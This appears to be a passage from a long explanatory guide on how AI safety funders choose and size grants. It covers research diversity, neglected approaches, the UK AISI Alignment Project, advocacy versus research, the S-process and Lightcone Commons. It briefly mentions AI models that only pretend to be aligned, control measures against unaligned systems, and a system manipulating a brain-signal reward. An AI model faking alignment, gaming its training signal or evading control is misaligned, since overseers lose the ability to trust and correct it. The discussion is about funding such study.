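In the chemists' problem, Kitcher also assumed that people can recognise a correct answer when they see one, but an alignment method might pass every available test and still fail in a more capable system. If a field tries ten methods and each has a 5% chance of looking successful when it isn't, there is a 40% chance that at least one misleads people, and a company in a hurry might adopt it. A funder who backs many methods should therefore also pay other people to try to break them.

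### Agreeing too early

A whole field can give up on a good idea because everyone has seen the same discouraging results. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman (2009)) uses stomach ulcers as an example. Around 1983, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published their paper on the bacteria that cause ulcers, and they won a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2005, according to lecture notes from the University of Washington. Scientists had considered bacteria as a cause long before and dropped the idea. If a few had kept working on it, they might have found the cause sooner.

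In Zollman's model, scientists choose between treatments without knowing which is best. Each uses the treatment that looks best so far, then updates their opinion using their own results and those of any colleagues they are in touch with. An early run of bad luck can make the better treatment look worse. If everyone then stops using it, nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake.

Suppose an old treatment works half the time and a new one works 60% of the time. Three groups each try the new one on ten patients and give it up if it works for fewer than half of them. The chance that all three groups give it up is about 10% if they pool their thirty results, and about 0.5% if each group sees only its own.

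The separate groups take longer to settle on the better treatment. There is a 42% chance that at least one of them gives it up, and that group may take years to return to it. In Zollman's (2007) computer simulations, communities were in some settings more reliable when their members knew less about each other's results, but more reliable communities took longer to reach the right answer.

Funders shouldn't take Zollman's result as a reason to keep research groups apart. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) stresses that the result holds only under certain conditions, and a funder can rarely tell whether a real field meets them. The more general finding, that a period of disagreement helps, holds up better across different models.

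Disagreement can also last too long. Zollman found that limited communication and strong initial opinions can each preserve diversity, but together they make people so slow to change their minds that the community does worse than with either alone. Concept Cartography's *transient diversity* quotes Zollman on this. Many alignment researchers already hold strong opinions, so a funder who wants diversity should encourage them to share results, including failures.

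The scientists in Zollman's model also get evidence on the question they care about. Alignment researchers can test a method on today's models, but not on systems that nobody has built. They might all settle on a method that works now and fails later. This is a reason to keep some people working on methods for much more capable systems, even when those methods do worse in current tests.

### When time is short

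A diverse field might have a 95% chance of finding the right method but need eight years, while a united field might have an 85% chance and need three. If dangerous AI is five years away, the united field is better. A funder who doesn't know when dangerous AI will arrive should prefer the diverse field only if the chance of having at least eight years is above about 89% (85 ÷ 95).

A deadline also strengthens the case for funding several methods at once. With plenty of time, a funder could try A first and turn to B only if A failed. The chance of success would still be 37%, and the funder would save the cost of B whenever A worked. If there isn't time to try one after the other, the funder has to start both now to get the same 37%.

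A short deadline favours starting several projects at once and closing the worst ones early. It also counts against approach B if B needs ten years of basic theory, no matter how independent it is of approach A. Kitcher's model leaves out this effect because he assumed that the methods' relative chances of success stay the same over any period.

### Neglected approaches

AE Studio, a software consultancy, looks for alignment ideas that few others are working on. It first put its consulting profits into brain-computer interfaces, hoping to make people better at solving problems such as alignment. AE Studio's *The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach* (2023) explains that the company changed its plans because it came to expect advanced AI sooner. The company now works with theorists who could use engineers, and builds prototypes of their ideas. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*,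 an outside summary, puts the team at about 15 full-time staff.

AE Studio's main argument is that nobody knows which ideas will solve alignment. It reports that fewer than one in ten alignment researchers it surveyed believed current methods would solve the core problem before AI matched people at most kinds of work. The survey is a good reason to look for alternatives, but it provides no evidence that any particular alternative will work.

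Most neglected ideas are probably neglected for good reason. Out of 100 such ideas, five might be promising. A reviewer who accepts 80% of the promising ideas and 20% of the others will approve four promising ideas and 19 poor ones. Building a cheap prototype first therefore makes sense, as long as the funder is prepared to stop after a bad result.

AE Studio also wants alignment methods that make models more capable. It reasons that developers would then keep these methods as they improved their systems. This might get a method adopted, but it also increases capabilities, a side effect that many safety researchers try to avoid. Another of the original proposals was to train AI on signals from people's brains. One critic thought this would encourage a system to manipulate the signal instead of doing what people want.

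Open Philanthropy, a larger funder now called Coefficient Giving, accepted much of the same reasoning but reached a more cautious conclusion. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), it offered about $40 million for work in 21 areas. It marked eight as favourites, including experiments on models that only pretend to be aligned. It set a high bar for three others, including entirely new plans for aligning systems far more capable than people. Yet it acknowledged that the existing approaches might all be inadequate for such systems.

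The high bar makes sense if reviewers can't tell good plans of this kind from bad ones. But Open Philanthropy said that its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew. If the other large funders know the same areas, they will all turn down a good idea from outside them. Hiring a reviewer with a different background may then do more for diversity than reserving money for unusual projects.

### The Alignment Project

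The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tried to bring new disciplines into the field. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* lists eleven areas, which UK AISI chose because it thought AI safety researchers underrated them. The project also funds research on control, which is meant to stop dangerous actions by systems that aren't aligned. Control can make up for a failure of alignment. If alignment fails 20% of the time, control fails 30% of the time, and the failures are independent, both fail 6% of the time.

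UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. In one project, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could shape the behaviour of AI systems. In another, the physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method that should make it easier to predict what kind of model will result. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

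UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states no preference between theory and experiment, or between quick results and long-term ones. Every proposal had to pass five tests: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver. Institute researchers helped shortlisted applicants improve their proposals for several weeks but did not sit on the final panel, so that they wouldn't argue for projects they had helped to shape.

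These rules protect the project against the charge that diversity is an excuse for weak work, but they may also keep out some of the most original proposals. A proposal with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 33% chance of passing them all. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process, by contrast, can fund a project because one evaluator is enthusiastic about it.

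The advice also takes up experts' time. If each of the 101 shortlisted proposals took four days of a researcher's time, the total would be 404 days, or nearly two years of one person's work. That may be worthwhile if it brings sixty capable teams into the field, but the grants require this time as well as money.

Research projects in different disciplines can still fail for the same reason. Many people hope to keep advanced AI safe by having humans, or weaker AI systems, supervise it. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* asks mathematicians when such supervision can be guaranteed to work, while UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* asks psychologists how to correct for the errors humans make in supervision. If supervision can't work for very capable systems, both lines of research may fail.

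If a plan needs two approaches to work and each independently has a 50% chance, the plan has a 25% chance of success. It would have a 75% chance if either approach were enough. UK AISI acknowledged that many of its alignment questions concern supervision and debate, and explained that its team and collaborators had concentrated on those areas.

The project adds less variety in types of work. It accepts non-technical proposals that fit its priorities, but grantees may not spend the money on lobbying. The new teams may also lose their funding too soon, because the recommended project length is 6 to 24 months. UK AISI had planned to open another round in summer 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme this year as unlikely. If other funders don't support them, some teams may leave the field just as they have learned enough to contribute.

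### Researchers and advocates

Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, argued in *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025) that AI governance should have more advocates than researchers. He estimated that the US had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time governance researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to 1.

The count is rough. Green-Lowe sorted people by job title, using websites and LinkedIn pages, and made snap judgements about who worked on AI governance. He left out his own ten staff and most researchers based in Britain, and he did not publish the list. After he allowed for the fact that some researchers also talk to legislators, the ratio was still almost three to one.

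He argues that research helps only if someone uses it, just as a surveyor is valuable to a crew of 1,000 builders but nearly useless to a builder working alone. He reckons that passing a law changes companies' incentives directly, while lobbying for it is one step away, drafting it is two, commenting on a draft is three, and writing a general paper on AI risk is at least four. The foundation's policy group would do well on this scale.

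A simple model shows how much this argument supports. Suppose influence on policy equals A × (1 + 0.02R), where A is the number of advocates and R is the number of researchers, so each researcher adds 2% to every advocate's effectiveness. With 56 advocates and 202 researchers, the result is about 282. The best split of the same 258 people is 154 advocates and 104 researchers, which gives about 474. In any model of this form, advocates should make up more than half the staff. But three advocates per researcher is best only if each researcher adds about 0.8% to an advocate's effectiveness, and nobody has measured that effect.

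The model also assumes that more influence is always good. *Position (2024)*, a paper on the need for technical research in AI governance, warns that badly designed rules could fail to make AI products safe, burden researchers and favour large companies over small ones. Suppose a well-designed law does 10 units of good and a badly designed one does 10 units of harm. If 60% of proposals are well designed, a successful campaign does 2 units of good on average. Research that raises the share to 80% would raise that average to 6 units, which does as much good as tripling the number of successful campaigns. If advocates already have good drafts that nobody is promoting, as Green-Lowe believes, more research would add much less.

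*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, repeats Green-Lowe's ratio and proposes one advocate, or perhaps three, for each researcher. He estimates that most of the world's most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. He also expects AI to speed up research much more than it speeds up political agreement, which would make advocates scarcer relative to researchers. He discloses that his organisation does this kind of advocacy. Green-Lowe also had an interest, because most of the field's institutional donors had declined to fund his group.

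The post also shows why an argument for diverse research can mislead funders of advocacy. A second team that repeats a successful experiment may add little, but a minister may need to hear the same warning from several independent people before acting. A funder may therefore be wrong to reject a fourth advocacy group for having the same message as the other three.

Some research directly makes advocates more effective. A professional advocate who commented on the post described an experiment by Social Change Lab, which tested how messages about eleven AI harms affected about 3,500 people. People raised job losses first on their own, but reading about them did little to make people act. Reading about AI in warfare increased concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. A campaign that relied on intuition could easily have chosen the wrong message. The evidence is a good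 reason to fund more advocates, along with research on what they should propose and how to explain it, but it doesn't establish an ideal ratio of one to the other.

### Approaches that undercut each other

The portfolio argument assumes that funding B leaves A's chances unchanged. Suppose A is a research group that needs access to a company's unreleased models, and B is a campaign to stop that company from building them. If the campaign makes the company less cooperative, A's chance of success might drop from 30% to 25%. Funding both would then give a 32.5% chance of success, slightly lower than the 33% from funding two teams on A.

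CeSIA's head accepts that advocacy groups that campaign bluntly may lose access to technical and diplomatic meetings. He suggests that some organisations should work inside institutions while others apply pressure from outside, as they do in older policy fields. This split may fail if officials see that the same donor funds both kinds of group and treat them as one campaign.

Technical projects can undercut political ones too. If AE Studio finds an alignment method that also makes models more capable, people negotiating a treaty may have less time to finish it.

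## How funders turn criteria into decisions

After considering a project's marginal impact, side effects and overlap with other projects, a grantmaker must decide whether to fund it and how much to give. Most AI safety funders leave this to the grantmaker's overall judgement. The Long-Term Future Fund, which concentrates on AI, has averaged its managers' scores. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses software that divides the money according to each evaluator's preferences. Two funders can agree about a project but reach different decisions because they combine opinions differently.

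### From search to follow-up

Grantmakers do much of their work before anyone applies, since a funder that only waits for applications will miss some promising people. 80,000 Hours describes grantmakers who look for founders at conferences, publish requests for proposals, and read new research to find people to ask what they would do with a million dollars. One travelled abroad to persuade a researcher to leave a corporate job and help run a safety organisation.

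Once a proposal exists, the grantmaker has to judge both the idea and the people. Knowledge of the field helps more with the idea. To assess the policy group, the foundation's grantmaker needs to know whether anyone has tried similar rules before and what stopped them, and whether legislators would take the group's director seriously. 80,000 Hours often heard grantmakers remark that someone wouldn't come across well on Capitol Hill. Such an impression may be right, but it is hard to check, and a grantmaker can easily confuse it with personal dislike.

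Applicants have a reason to present themselves favourably, so grantmakers also talk to former colleagues and to experts with no stake in the result. The decision may still be difficult. 80,000 Hours describes an applicant, a composite of real cases, whose last project collapsed because he screamed at his staff. He has since had anger management training, and his new team seems to get on with him. The grantmaker has to decide how much his past behaviour should count and, if they fund the project, how to find out whether it has resumed.

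Instead of fully funding or rejecting a proposal, a funder can pay for part of the work, promise more money if the team reaches a milestone, or back the same people to do a different project. Suppose the foundation thinks the fellowship has an even chance of doing well. If it pays $400,000 for one group of fellows and promises the other $600,000 only if that group succeeds, it spends $700,000 on average instead of $1 million. But the fellowship then can't offer its own staff long contracts, and good staff may leave.

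The grantmaker then writes up the case for whoever approves the grant, explaining the deciding points and the strength of the evidence. In some jobs, a donor approves the grant directly. According to 80,000 Hours, donors usually know less about the field than the grantmaker and care more about whether a grant excites them personally. This puts a project that takes ten minutes to explain at a disadvantage, even if it is good.

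After making a grant, some grantmakers talk to the grantee every other week and others once a year. 80,000 Hours heard several stories of grantees who were shocked when their funding ended, even though the grantmaker had tried to tell them that they weren't doing well. Some of these grantees would not have been shocked if both sides had written down at the start what renewal depended on.

### When other funders have said no

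Projects that other funders have refused tend to be worse than average, and this adverse selection can be severe. Suppose 40 of 100 proposals are good, and one funder supports three quarters of the good ones and a quarter of the rest. That leaves 10 good proposals and 45 poor ones, so 18% of the remainder are good. If a second, equally skilled funder then chooses from the remainder, about 7% of the proposals still unfunded are good.

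The fall to 7% assumes that the two funders make their mistakes independently. If one of them simply relied on the other's opinion, its refusal would add no information. A refusal also means little if the funder has run out of money or doesn't support that kind of work.

Donors may also hold back from projects they like. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* compares donors with business investors, who want to invest first because early investors get more shares for their money. Donors would rather give last, because whatever others give leaves them more to spend on projects that only they care about. If every donor waits for the others, a good project can look as though the whole field has rejected it.

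### Published criteria

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published six considerations for AI governance grants. An applicant's planned activities should follow from its theory of change, and its budget should be reasonable for its goals. The applicant should have succeeded at similar work before, make sound decisions under uncertainty and know what could go wrong. The grant amount should also suit the size of the fund. Open Philanthropy said it judged applications holistically, so grantmakers could weigh the six considerations as they saw fit.

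The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports emerging technologies, offers grants, computing power and office space through its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*. It gives priority to projects that put AI at the centre and whose teams want to work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin. It is building these hubs because it worries that computing power, talent and decisions are becoming too concentrated. The Cooperative AI Foundation selects projects by subject. It supports research on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people, so the university's interpretability group would probably be outside its scope, however good the work was.

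A team of theorists in Toronto could do well on all six of Open Philanthropy's considerations and have little chance at Foresight. The team would know this before applying, because it can check a criterion like location itself, whereas a funder has to judge whether it makes "sound decisions under uncertainty". Narrow criteria save applicants time, but they also exclude good projects for reasons unrelated to quality.

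The Survival and Flourishing Fund refers applicants to the priorities of its main donor, Jaan Tallinn. Shapira (2026) explains in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* that Tallinn divides work on extinction risk into restrictive and constructive efforts. Restrictive efforts include liability laws, certificates for large data centres and a global off switch. Constructive efforts aim to make advanced AI go well if it comes anyway, for example through AI systems with quantitative safety guidelines that people can understand. The list showed Shapira, one of the fund's evaluators in 2026, what Tallinn cared about, but not whether a campaign for liability laws should get money before a laboratory working on chips that shut themselves down.

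Funders also differ in how much they ask of applicants. Astralis Foundation expects the first application in its call on middle powers to take under an hour. It promises a reply within four weeks and a final decision within eight, and it lists what it won't fund. Lightcone Commons asks only what the applicant is working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved and a few practical details. Short forms attract people who wouldn't write a thirty-page proposal, but evaluators then have to find out more for themselves.

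### Holistic judgement and single scores

In a holistic evaluation, one grantmaker considers everything known about a project and forms an overall view, which a senior colleague may challenge. The grantmaker can consider facts that no form would cover, such as an applicant having screamed at his staff, and can stop as soon as they find a fatal flaw. But another grantmaker might reach the opposite view from the same facts, and it would be hard to identify which consideration made the difference.

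The Long-Term Future Fund used numerical ratings, which made disagreements easier to see. One manager investigated each application and rated it from −5 to +5, and colleagues could add their own ratings. Managers could give a negative rating to a project they thought would do harm. The fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold, which was usually between 2.0 and 2.5 but was once 2.9. A fund can raise its threshold when money is short.

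Averaging ratings favours projects that everyone quite likes. Ratings of 3, 3 and 3 pass a bar of 2.9, but ratings of 5, 5 and −2 average about 2.7 and fail. Without the −2, the second project would have averaged 5 and passed. Rejecting it may be a good result if the sceptic had spotted a real danger, but a bad one if the sceptic just disliked the topic.

A single rating also hides the reasons behind it. Two managers might both give the interpretability group a 3, one because she thinks the idea is excellent and the team weak, the other because he thinks the opposite. They appear to agree, although one of them must be badly wrong about the team.

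### How the S-process divides money

In the S-process (the S stands for "simulation"), evaluators judge applicants without having to agree with each other. For each applicant, an evaluator sets the value of the first dollar, the amount after which more money would be useless, and how the value of an additional dollar changes between those points. Evaluators also set a value for money kept for a later round. The software then takes evaluators in turn, each time giving $1,000 of one evaluator's budget to whatever that evaluator values most, given what each project has already received from everyone.

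If the curve is a straight line, the value of the next dollar is

v(x) = v₀ × (1 − x/L)

where v₀ is the value of the first dollar, x is the amount the project has received so far, and L is the last useful dollar. Suppose two evaluators have $200,000 each, and both value unspent money at 2. They rate projects X and Y as follows.

| | X: first dollar | X: last useful dollar | Y: first dollar | Y: last useful dollar |
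|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 10 | $400,000 | 2 | $200,000 |
| Evaluator 2 | 0 | none | 8 | $200,000 |

Evaluator 1 gives $1,000 to X on every turn. The next dollar for X is worth 7.5 to Evaluator 1 when X has $100,000, and 5 when X has $200,000. At that point X is still a better use of money than Y or saving, but Evaluator 1's budget has run out. Evaluator 2 gives only to Y. The next dollar for Y is worth 4 to Evaluator 2 when Y has $100,000, and 2 when Y has $150,000. A saved dollar is also worth 2, so Evaluator 2 stops there. X gets $200,000, Y gets $150,000 and the fund keeps $50,000.

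A panel that averaged the first-dollar values would give both projects a 5. If it required an average of 6, it would fund neither and leave all $400,000 unspent.

Whether the S-process does better than the panel depends on which evaluator is right. Evaluator 1 thinks the $200,000 for X does 7.5 units of good per dollar on average, and Evaluator 2 thinks it does none. If each is equally likely to be right, the expected value is 3.75 units per dollar, compared with 2 for saving the money. But if Evaluator 2 is sure that X is worthless because a similar project has already failed, and Evaluator 1 doesn't know about that failure, the money is wasted. The fund's evaluators therefore meet to discuss their choices before the software makes the final allocation, and the software shows them where they disagree most.

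The other two settings, the shape of the curve and the most money Y could use, matter as much as the first-dollar value. If Evaluator 2 thinks that most of Y's budget is about equally useful and that the value drops sharply only near the end, the curve might be v = 8 × (1 − (x/L)²), and Y gets about $173,000 instead of $150,000. If Evaluator 2 keeps the straight line but believes that Y could use up to $400,000, Y gets the evaluator's entire $200,000. An applicant who makes a credible case for a larger budget therefore tends to get more, even if the evaluator's first-dollar value stays the same.

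Evaluators who like the same project share its cost. If Evaluator 1 had no interest in X and rated Y the same as Evaluator 2, each would give Y $75,000. Y's total would still be $150,000 because the software includes what one evaluator has already given when it calculates the value of the next dollar to the other.

The donor decides how much money each evaluator directs. In the fund's round in the second half of 2021, which gave out $9.6 million, the evaluator with the most money directed about twice as much as the one with the least. Evaluators with a conflict of interest could answer questions about the organisation concerned but couldn't fund it or otherwise discuss it.

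This arrangement suits a field whose experts disagree about fundamentals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Nate Soares, who thinks most alignment plans miss the central problem, as one of that year's twelve evaluators. On a panel that averaged scores, someone with his views could lower the rating of nearly every alignment project. In the S-process, he could put his share of the money into the few plans he believed in, and the other evaluators could still fund the rest.

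### The strain of 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes six to eight months to complete a round. For projects that can't wait that long, it also makes speculation grants, which usually arrive within a month of approval. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses the trusted individuals who decide on these grants. An application usually needs a speculation grant to be evaluated in the main round. The fund says that more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. Evaluators can add an application that hasn't, but they rarely do.

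Even after this test, the evaluators faced more than 200 applications in 2026. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the process "was clearly breaking down". Zvi Mowshowitz had by then been an evaluator four times and already knew many of the applicants. The fund asks evaluators for about 30 hours, including meetings, which leaves less than nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz has sometimes spent several times as long.

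The main round was also much larger than planned, at $63 million. The fund had twelve evaluators for it, six of them general, three focused on freedom and three on fairness. That is $5.25 million per evaluator, or $175,000 for each of an evaluator's 30 hours. A mistake on one large grant could easily waste more money than it would have cost to pay someone to investigate the grant for a month.

Some of the pressure came from the rule that every evaluator had to become familiar with every application. Mowshowitz complains that they also had to go back through all the applications several times, for little benefit. If three evaluators read each application instead of twelve, each evaluator would have about 50 to read and 36 minutes for each one. But fewer people would then notice an unusual project, and one outside everyone's speciality might get no serious reading at all. Mowshowitz thinks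 better software and more human help could also have saved time, and he saw large gains from changes the fund made during the round.

### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, designed Lightcone Commons to remove some of these burdens and to open the S-process to other donors. According to *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), evaluators may ignore applications outside their field and don't have to attend meetings. A screening team first reads and labels every application. Habryka plans a round every three months.

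Donors can rank projects themselves or hand some of their money to evaluators they trust. They can see all the applications and nearly all the evaluations before they commit anything. Habryka suggests that donors spend about 10 hours reading to choose among unfamiliar evaluators, or about 50 to pick projects directly. For a busy donor with a few million dollars to give, that is far less work than starting a foundation.

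Donors who want to fund the same project split its cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose a donor with $3 million wants a project to receive up to $100,000, while a keener donor with $1 million wants it to receive up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, and the keener donor pays the remaining $50,000 alone, so each pays $75,000. Under this rule, neither gains much by waiting for the other to give first.

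Urgent projects can get money from direct grantors, who have a donor's permission to spend a set budget on their own judgement. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round also funds it, the first $10,000 from the round goes back into the grantor's budget. A grantor who often backs projects that the evaluators later reject will therefore run out of money unless a donor tops up the budget.

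Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, and the platform takes another 3%. An evaluator who directs $1 million earns $20,000, which is more than many non-profits pay for this kind of work. But evaluators earn nothing on money that a donor keeps, which gives them a mild incentive to recommend spending it now.

Nobody on the platform can block someone else's grant. In the example with X and Y, suppose Evaluator 2 thinks that X would do 8 units of harm per dollar. If each evaluator is equally likely to be right, the $200,000 for X has an expected value of −0.25 units per dollar. Evaluator 2 can argue against the grant, but Evaluator 1 can still make it. Averaging the evaluators' views, as the Long-Term Future Fund does, would have stopped it. The S-process is therefore good for finding neglected projects when the risk is that they achieve nothing, but it is riskier when projects might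 do harm.

By November, Lightcone Commons had decided the grants for its first round, which it expected to total about $45 million. Other funders have begun to use the platform. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* invites applications to a separate fund and also enters them in the standard round. Habryka had already imported recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund. Sharing applications helps with adverse selection, because a funder who can read other people's evaluations doesn't have to guess why they rejected an application.

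### The dispute over written scoring

The Center for AI Policy, Jason Green-Lowe's advocacy group in Washington, stopped work in 2025 because the main AI safety funders had all declined to fund it and it could no longer pay its staff. Green-Lowe published parts of the correspondence and argued that these funders were giving away hundreds of millions of dollars without formal standards.

Open Philanthropy gave the most informative reply. It liked the Center's policy ideas but doubted its political skills, and thought its lobbying record was better than expected but still too weak. It said it set a particularly high bar for groups with the Center's legal status, because donors to them get less favourable tax treatment, but it didn't say where the bar was or how far below it the Center fell. Longview wrote that the Center was doing good work, but that it knew of more promising policy projects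 than its donors could fund. Macroscopic gave no reason. The Long-Term Future Fund had sent a standard rejection the year before. The Survival and Flourishing Fund passed on anonymous comments, and one of its evaluators admitted to relying mainly on what people in Washington had said.

Green-Lowe had seen a very different system during the five years he spent running grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties, where federal law required written scoring. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised, three for enrolling its clients in health insurance and two for helping them raise their incomes. Independent judges scored the things that couldn't be counted. The organisers averaged the judges' scores, ranked the applications and published the results.

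Green-Lowe thinks AI safety funders should do something similar, for two main reasons. Applicants could see what funders wanted and plan for it, or decide not to apply. He says he might have turned down the job of building up the Center if he had known in 2023 what donors expected. Written scores would also make it harder for grantmakers to favour work they happen to like. He looked up the staff who handled AI safety grants at five large funders and found nobody who had made grants at a conventional foundation, but many with a background in research. He suspects this makes them too generous to researchers. He would still let grantmakers overrule the total if they wrote down why.

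Green-Lowe points to several foundations that publish detailed scoring sheets, although a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund had wrongly told him that no functional fund anywhere had formal criteria. The manager had a better argument against formal criteria at his own fund, which deliberately employs people with different principles. A common scoring sheet would have removed some of that variety, so Green-Lowe suggests that each manager could publish a separate one.

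Another grantmaker objected that applicants would game any target. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to raise it. If advocacy groups earned a point for every meeting in Congress, a group that held 200 pointless meetings would outscore one that held 40 with the staff drafting the relevant bill. Lightcone Commons similarly argues that few measures of a grant's quality are reliable and even fewer are hard to game.

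Green-Lowe's answer is to measure quality as well. When he assessed homeless shelters, he counted the people sleeping in beds and also checked that the beds were clean and large enough. A shelter that scored better on both had really improved. He compares this with restaurant inspections, where the easiest way to pass is usually to clean the kitchen. He also doubts that many groups would bother to cheat on a five-page scoring sheet for a $1 million grant.

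A clean bed for a homeless person is close to what a shelter's funder wants to achieve, whereas a meeting in Congress is several uncertain steps away from reducing the risk of catastrophe. An evaluator could give five points for a meeting with the right staff and a fifth of a point for any other, which would put the group with 40 good meetings ahead by 200 points to 40. But someone would have to decide who the right staff were and whether they had listened. The score would then depend on the same judgement that Green-Lowe wanted to constrain, though other people could at least see and challenge it.

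Goodhart's law is also a better argument against publishing exact targets than against keeping scores. If a grantmaker scores each application privately, before talking to colleagues, applicants have no target to game. The fund could still publish its general criteria and tell each rejected applicant which ones mattered most. Open Philanthropy's reply came close to this by mentioning political skills and the lobbying record, although Green-Lowe could match it with only about half of the six published considerations.

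The letters are good evidence of how little funders tell applicants, but weaker evidence of how funders decide. A short letter can follow a long investigation, and a funder may not want to criticise named people in writing. Grantmakers' accounts of their own work support Green-Lowe more strongly, since 80,000 Hours also found that grantmakers rely heavily on rules of thumb and gut feeling. Even the S-process has no compulsory scoring sheet. Habryka first wrote that the Survival and Flourishing Fund required one, but withdrew the claim when a reader questioned it. The reader then guessed that Habryka had heard about an optional checklist, which an AI tool used to suggest improvements to evaluators' notes.

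The letters also don't show whether the Center deserved the money. The five refusals are weaker evidence against it than five independent refusals would be, because Longview said its own funds were short, and the evaluator who relied on people in Washington may have repeated an opinion that other funders had already heard.

Even with a scoring sheet, someone would still have had to choose the weights, and that choice could have decided the result. Suppose the foundation gives the university group 9 out of 10 for its team and 4 for counterfactual impact, and gives the policy group 6 and 8. With equal weights, the policy group wins by 7 to 6.5. If the team counts for 60%, the university group wins by 7 to 6.8. A grantmaker who prefers research could choose weights that favour it, perhaps without noticing, but the weights would be written down, so a colleague could ask about them.

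Adding up points can also hide a fatal flaw. With three equally weighted criteria, a project that gets full marks for its team and budget but none for whether anyone would use the results would still get two thirds of the points, although it would achieve nothing. A funder can prevent this by setting a minimum score for each criterion, as the UK AI Security Institute does, but this also excludes some good projects that are weak on one criterion.

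All this would cost little money. Green-Lowe estimates that Open Philanthropy could have spent about $600,000 a year on designing and explaining scoring sheets for AI governance, or roughly half a percent of what it gave in that area. But experienced staff are scarcer than money, and in 2026 the time they spent on scoring sheets was time taken from investigating grants. The case for scoring sheets is strongest when a call attracts hundreds of similar applications, because one sheet can be used for all of them, and weakest for a single unusual grant.

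Some people want to go further and put every project on one scale. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund once suggested counting micro-dooms, each a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A project that lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points would prevent 100 of them. He later decided that such estimates were too difficult and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best guess. Green-Lowe replied that grantmakers who can't estimate a project's effect to within a factor of ten don't know enough to choose between projects, and might as well fund everything plausible in the best category.

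That goes too far, since a grantmaker can still compare two fellowships on their costs and mentors. But Green-Lowe has a point about choosing between a fellowship and a policy group, because gut feeling doesn't give grantmakers a common unit for comparing them either.

Coefficient does make such calculations for advocacy in other fields. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes one about the Jones Act, which restricts shipping between US ports to American vessels. Under its current minimum return for global health and wellbeing, Coefficient could spend $1.7 million for a 1% chance of getting the law repealed ten years early. This implies early repeal would be worth about $170 billion in Coefficient's units. The 1% is as much of a guess as any figure in AI safety, but economists can estimate the value of cheaper shipping from existing trade. Nobody has comparable data on how far a law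 about AI would lower the risk of catastrophe.

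## How to judge the value of a job

Choosing a job raises many of the same questions as making a grant, but a person can seldom reduce the risk by taking several jobs at once. Suppose an engineer has three offers: an interpretability research job with a university group, a job on a frontier AI company's safety team, and a place on a five-year computer science doctorate.

The value of a job offer depends on four things. Direct work is the good a person does while in the job. Career capital is the skills, reputation and contacts that help them achieve more later. Personal fit is how well they would do this job compared with other jobs and other people. Their effect on the employer is whatever the organisation does with the extra capacity they give it.

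80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) argues that career capital can matter more than direct work at the start of a career, because junior staff achieve little and have many years left to use what they learn. Suppose an engineer would do 10 units of good a year for ten years after her first job. If that job makes her 20% more productive, it adds 20 units, or two years' worth of work, but it adds nothing if she then leaves the field.

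Fit affects career capital as well as direct work, because people learn more in jobs they do well. Fit also includes temperament. For jobs at frontier AI companies, 80,000 Hours looks for people who understand the risks well, question the value of their own work, resist social pressure and could afford to leave.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) explains that, as a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, good or bad. If a company does 5,000 units of harm a year and an employee makes it 0.1% more effective, the employee adds 5 units of harm. A safety researcher who also does 10 units of good would still leave the world 5 units better off, while a marketing manager who does no safety work would leave it 5 units worse off.

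### Replaceability

An employee's direct work overstates the difference she makes, because someone else might have done the job. If the engineer would do 10 units of good and the runner-up would do 8, hiring her adds 2 units, plus or minus what the runner-up does instead. The total is 7 if the runner-up joins a safety non-profit and adds 5 units there, or −1 if the runner-up goes into capabilities research and does 3 units of harm. She then has to do the same calculation for the university and compare the two totals.

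If she turns the job down, the employer may also hire nobody. With a 25% chance of the post staying empty, she adds 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4 units by taking it, before counting what the runner-up does instead. 80,000 Hours takes the high salaries and fast hiring at AI companies as signs that these companies are short of talent, so an extra candidate probably increases the total work they do. This is less likely on their safety teams. One researcher about to join such a team thought that many more people wanted these jobs than the companies could hire.

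Taking a harmful job can increase the total harm, although some people use replaceability to defend it, arguing that someone else would do the work anyway. A job offer is some evidence that the employer expects the candidate to do better than the runner-up, and doing a harmful job better causes more harm. If the candidate would do 10 units of harm and the runner-up would do 8, the candidate adds 2 by taking the job. 80,000 Hours also thinks there is a strong moral case against doing harmful work oneself, even if it would happen regardless.

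### Safety jobs at frontier AI companies

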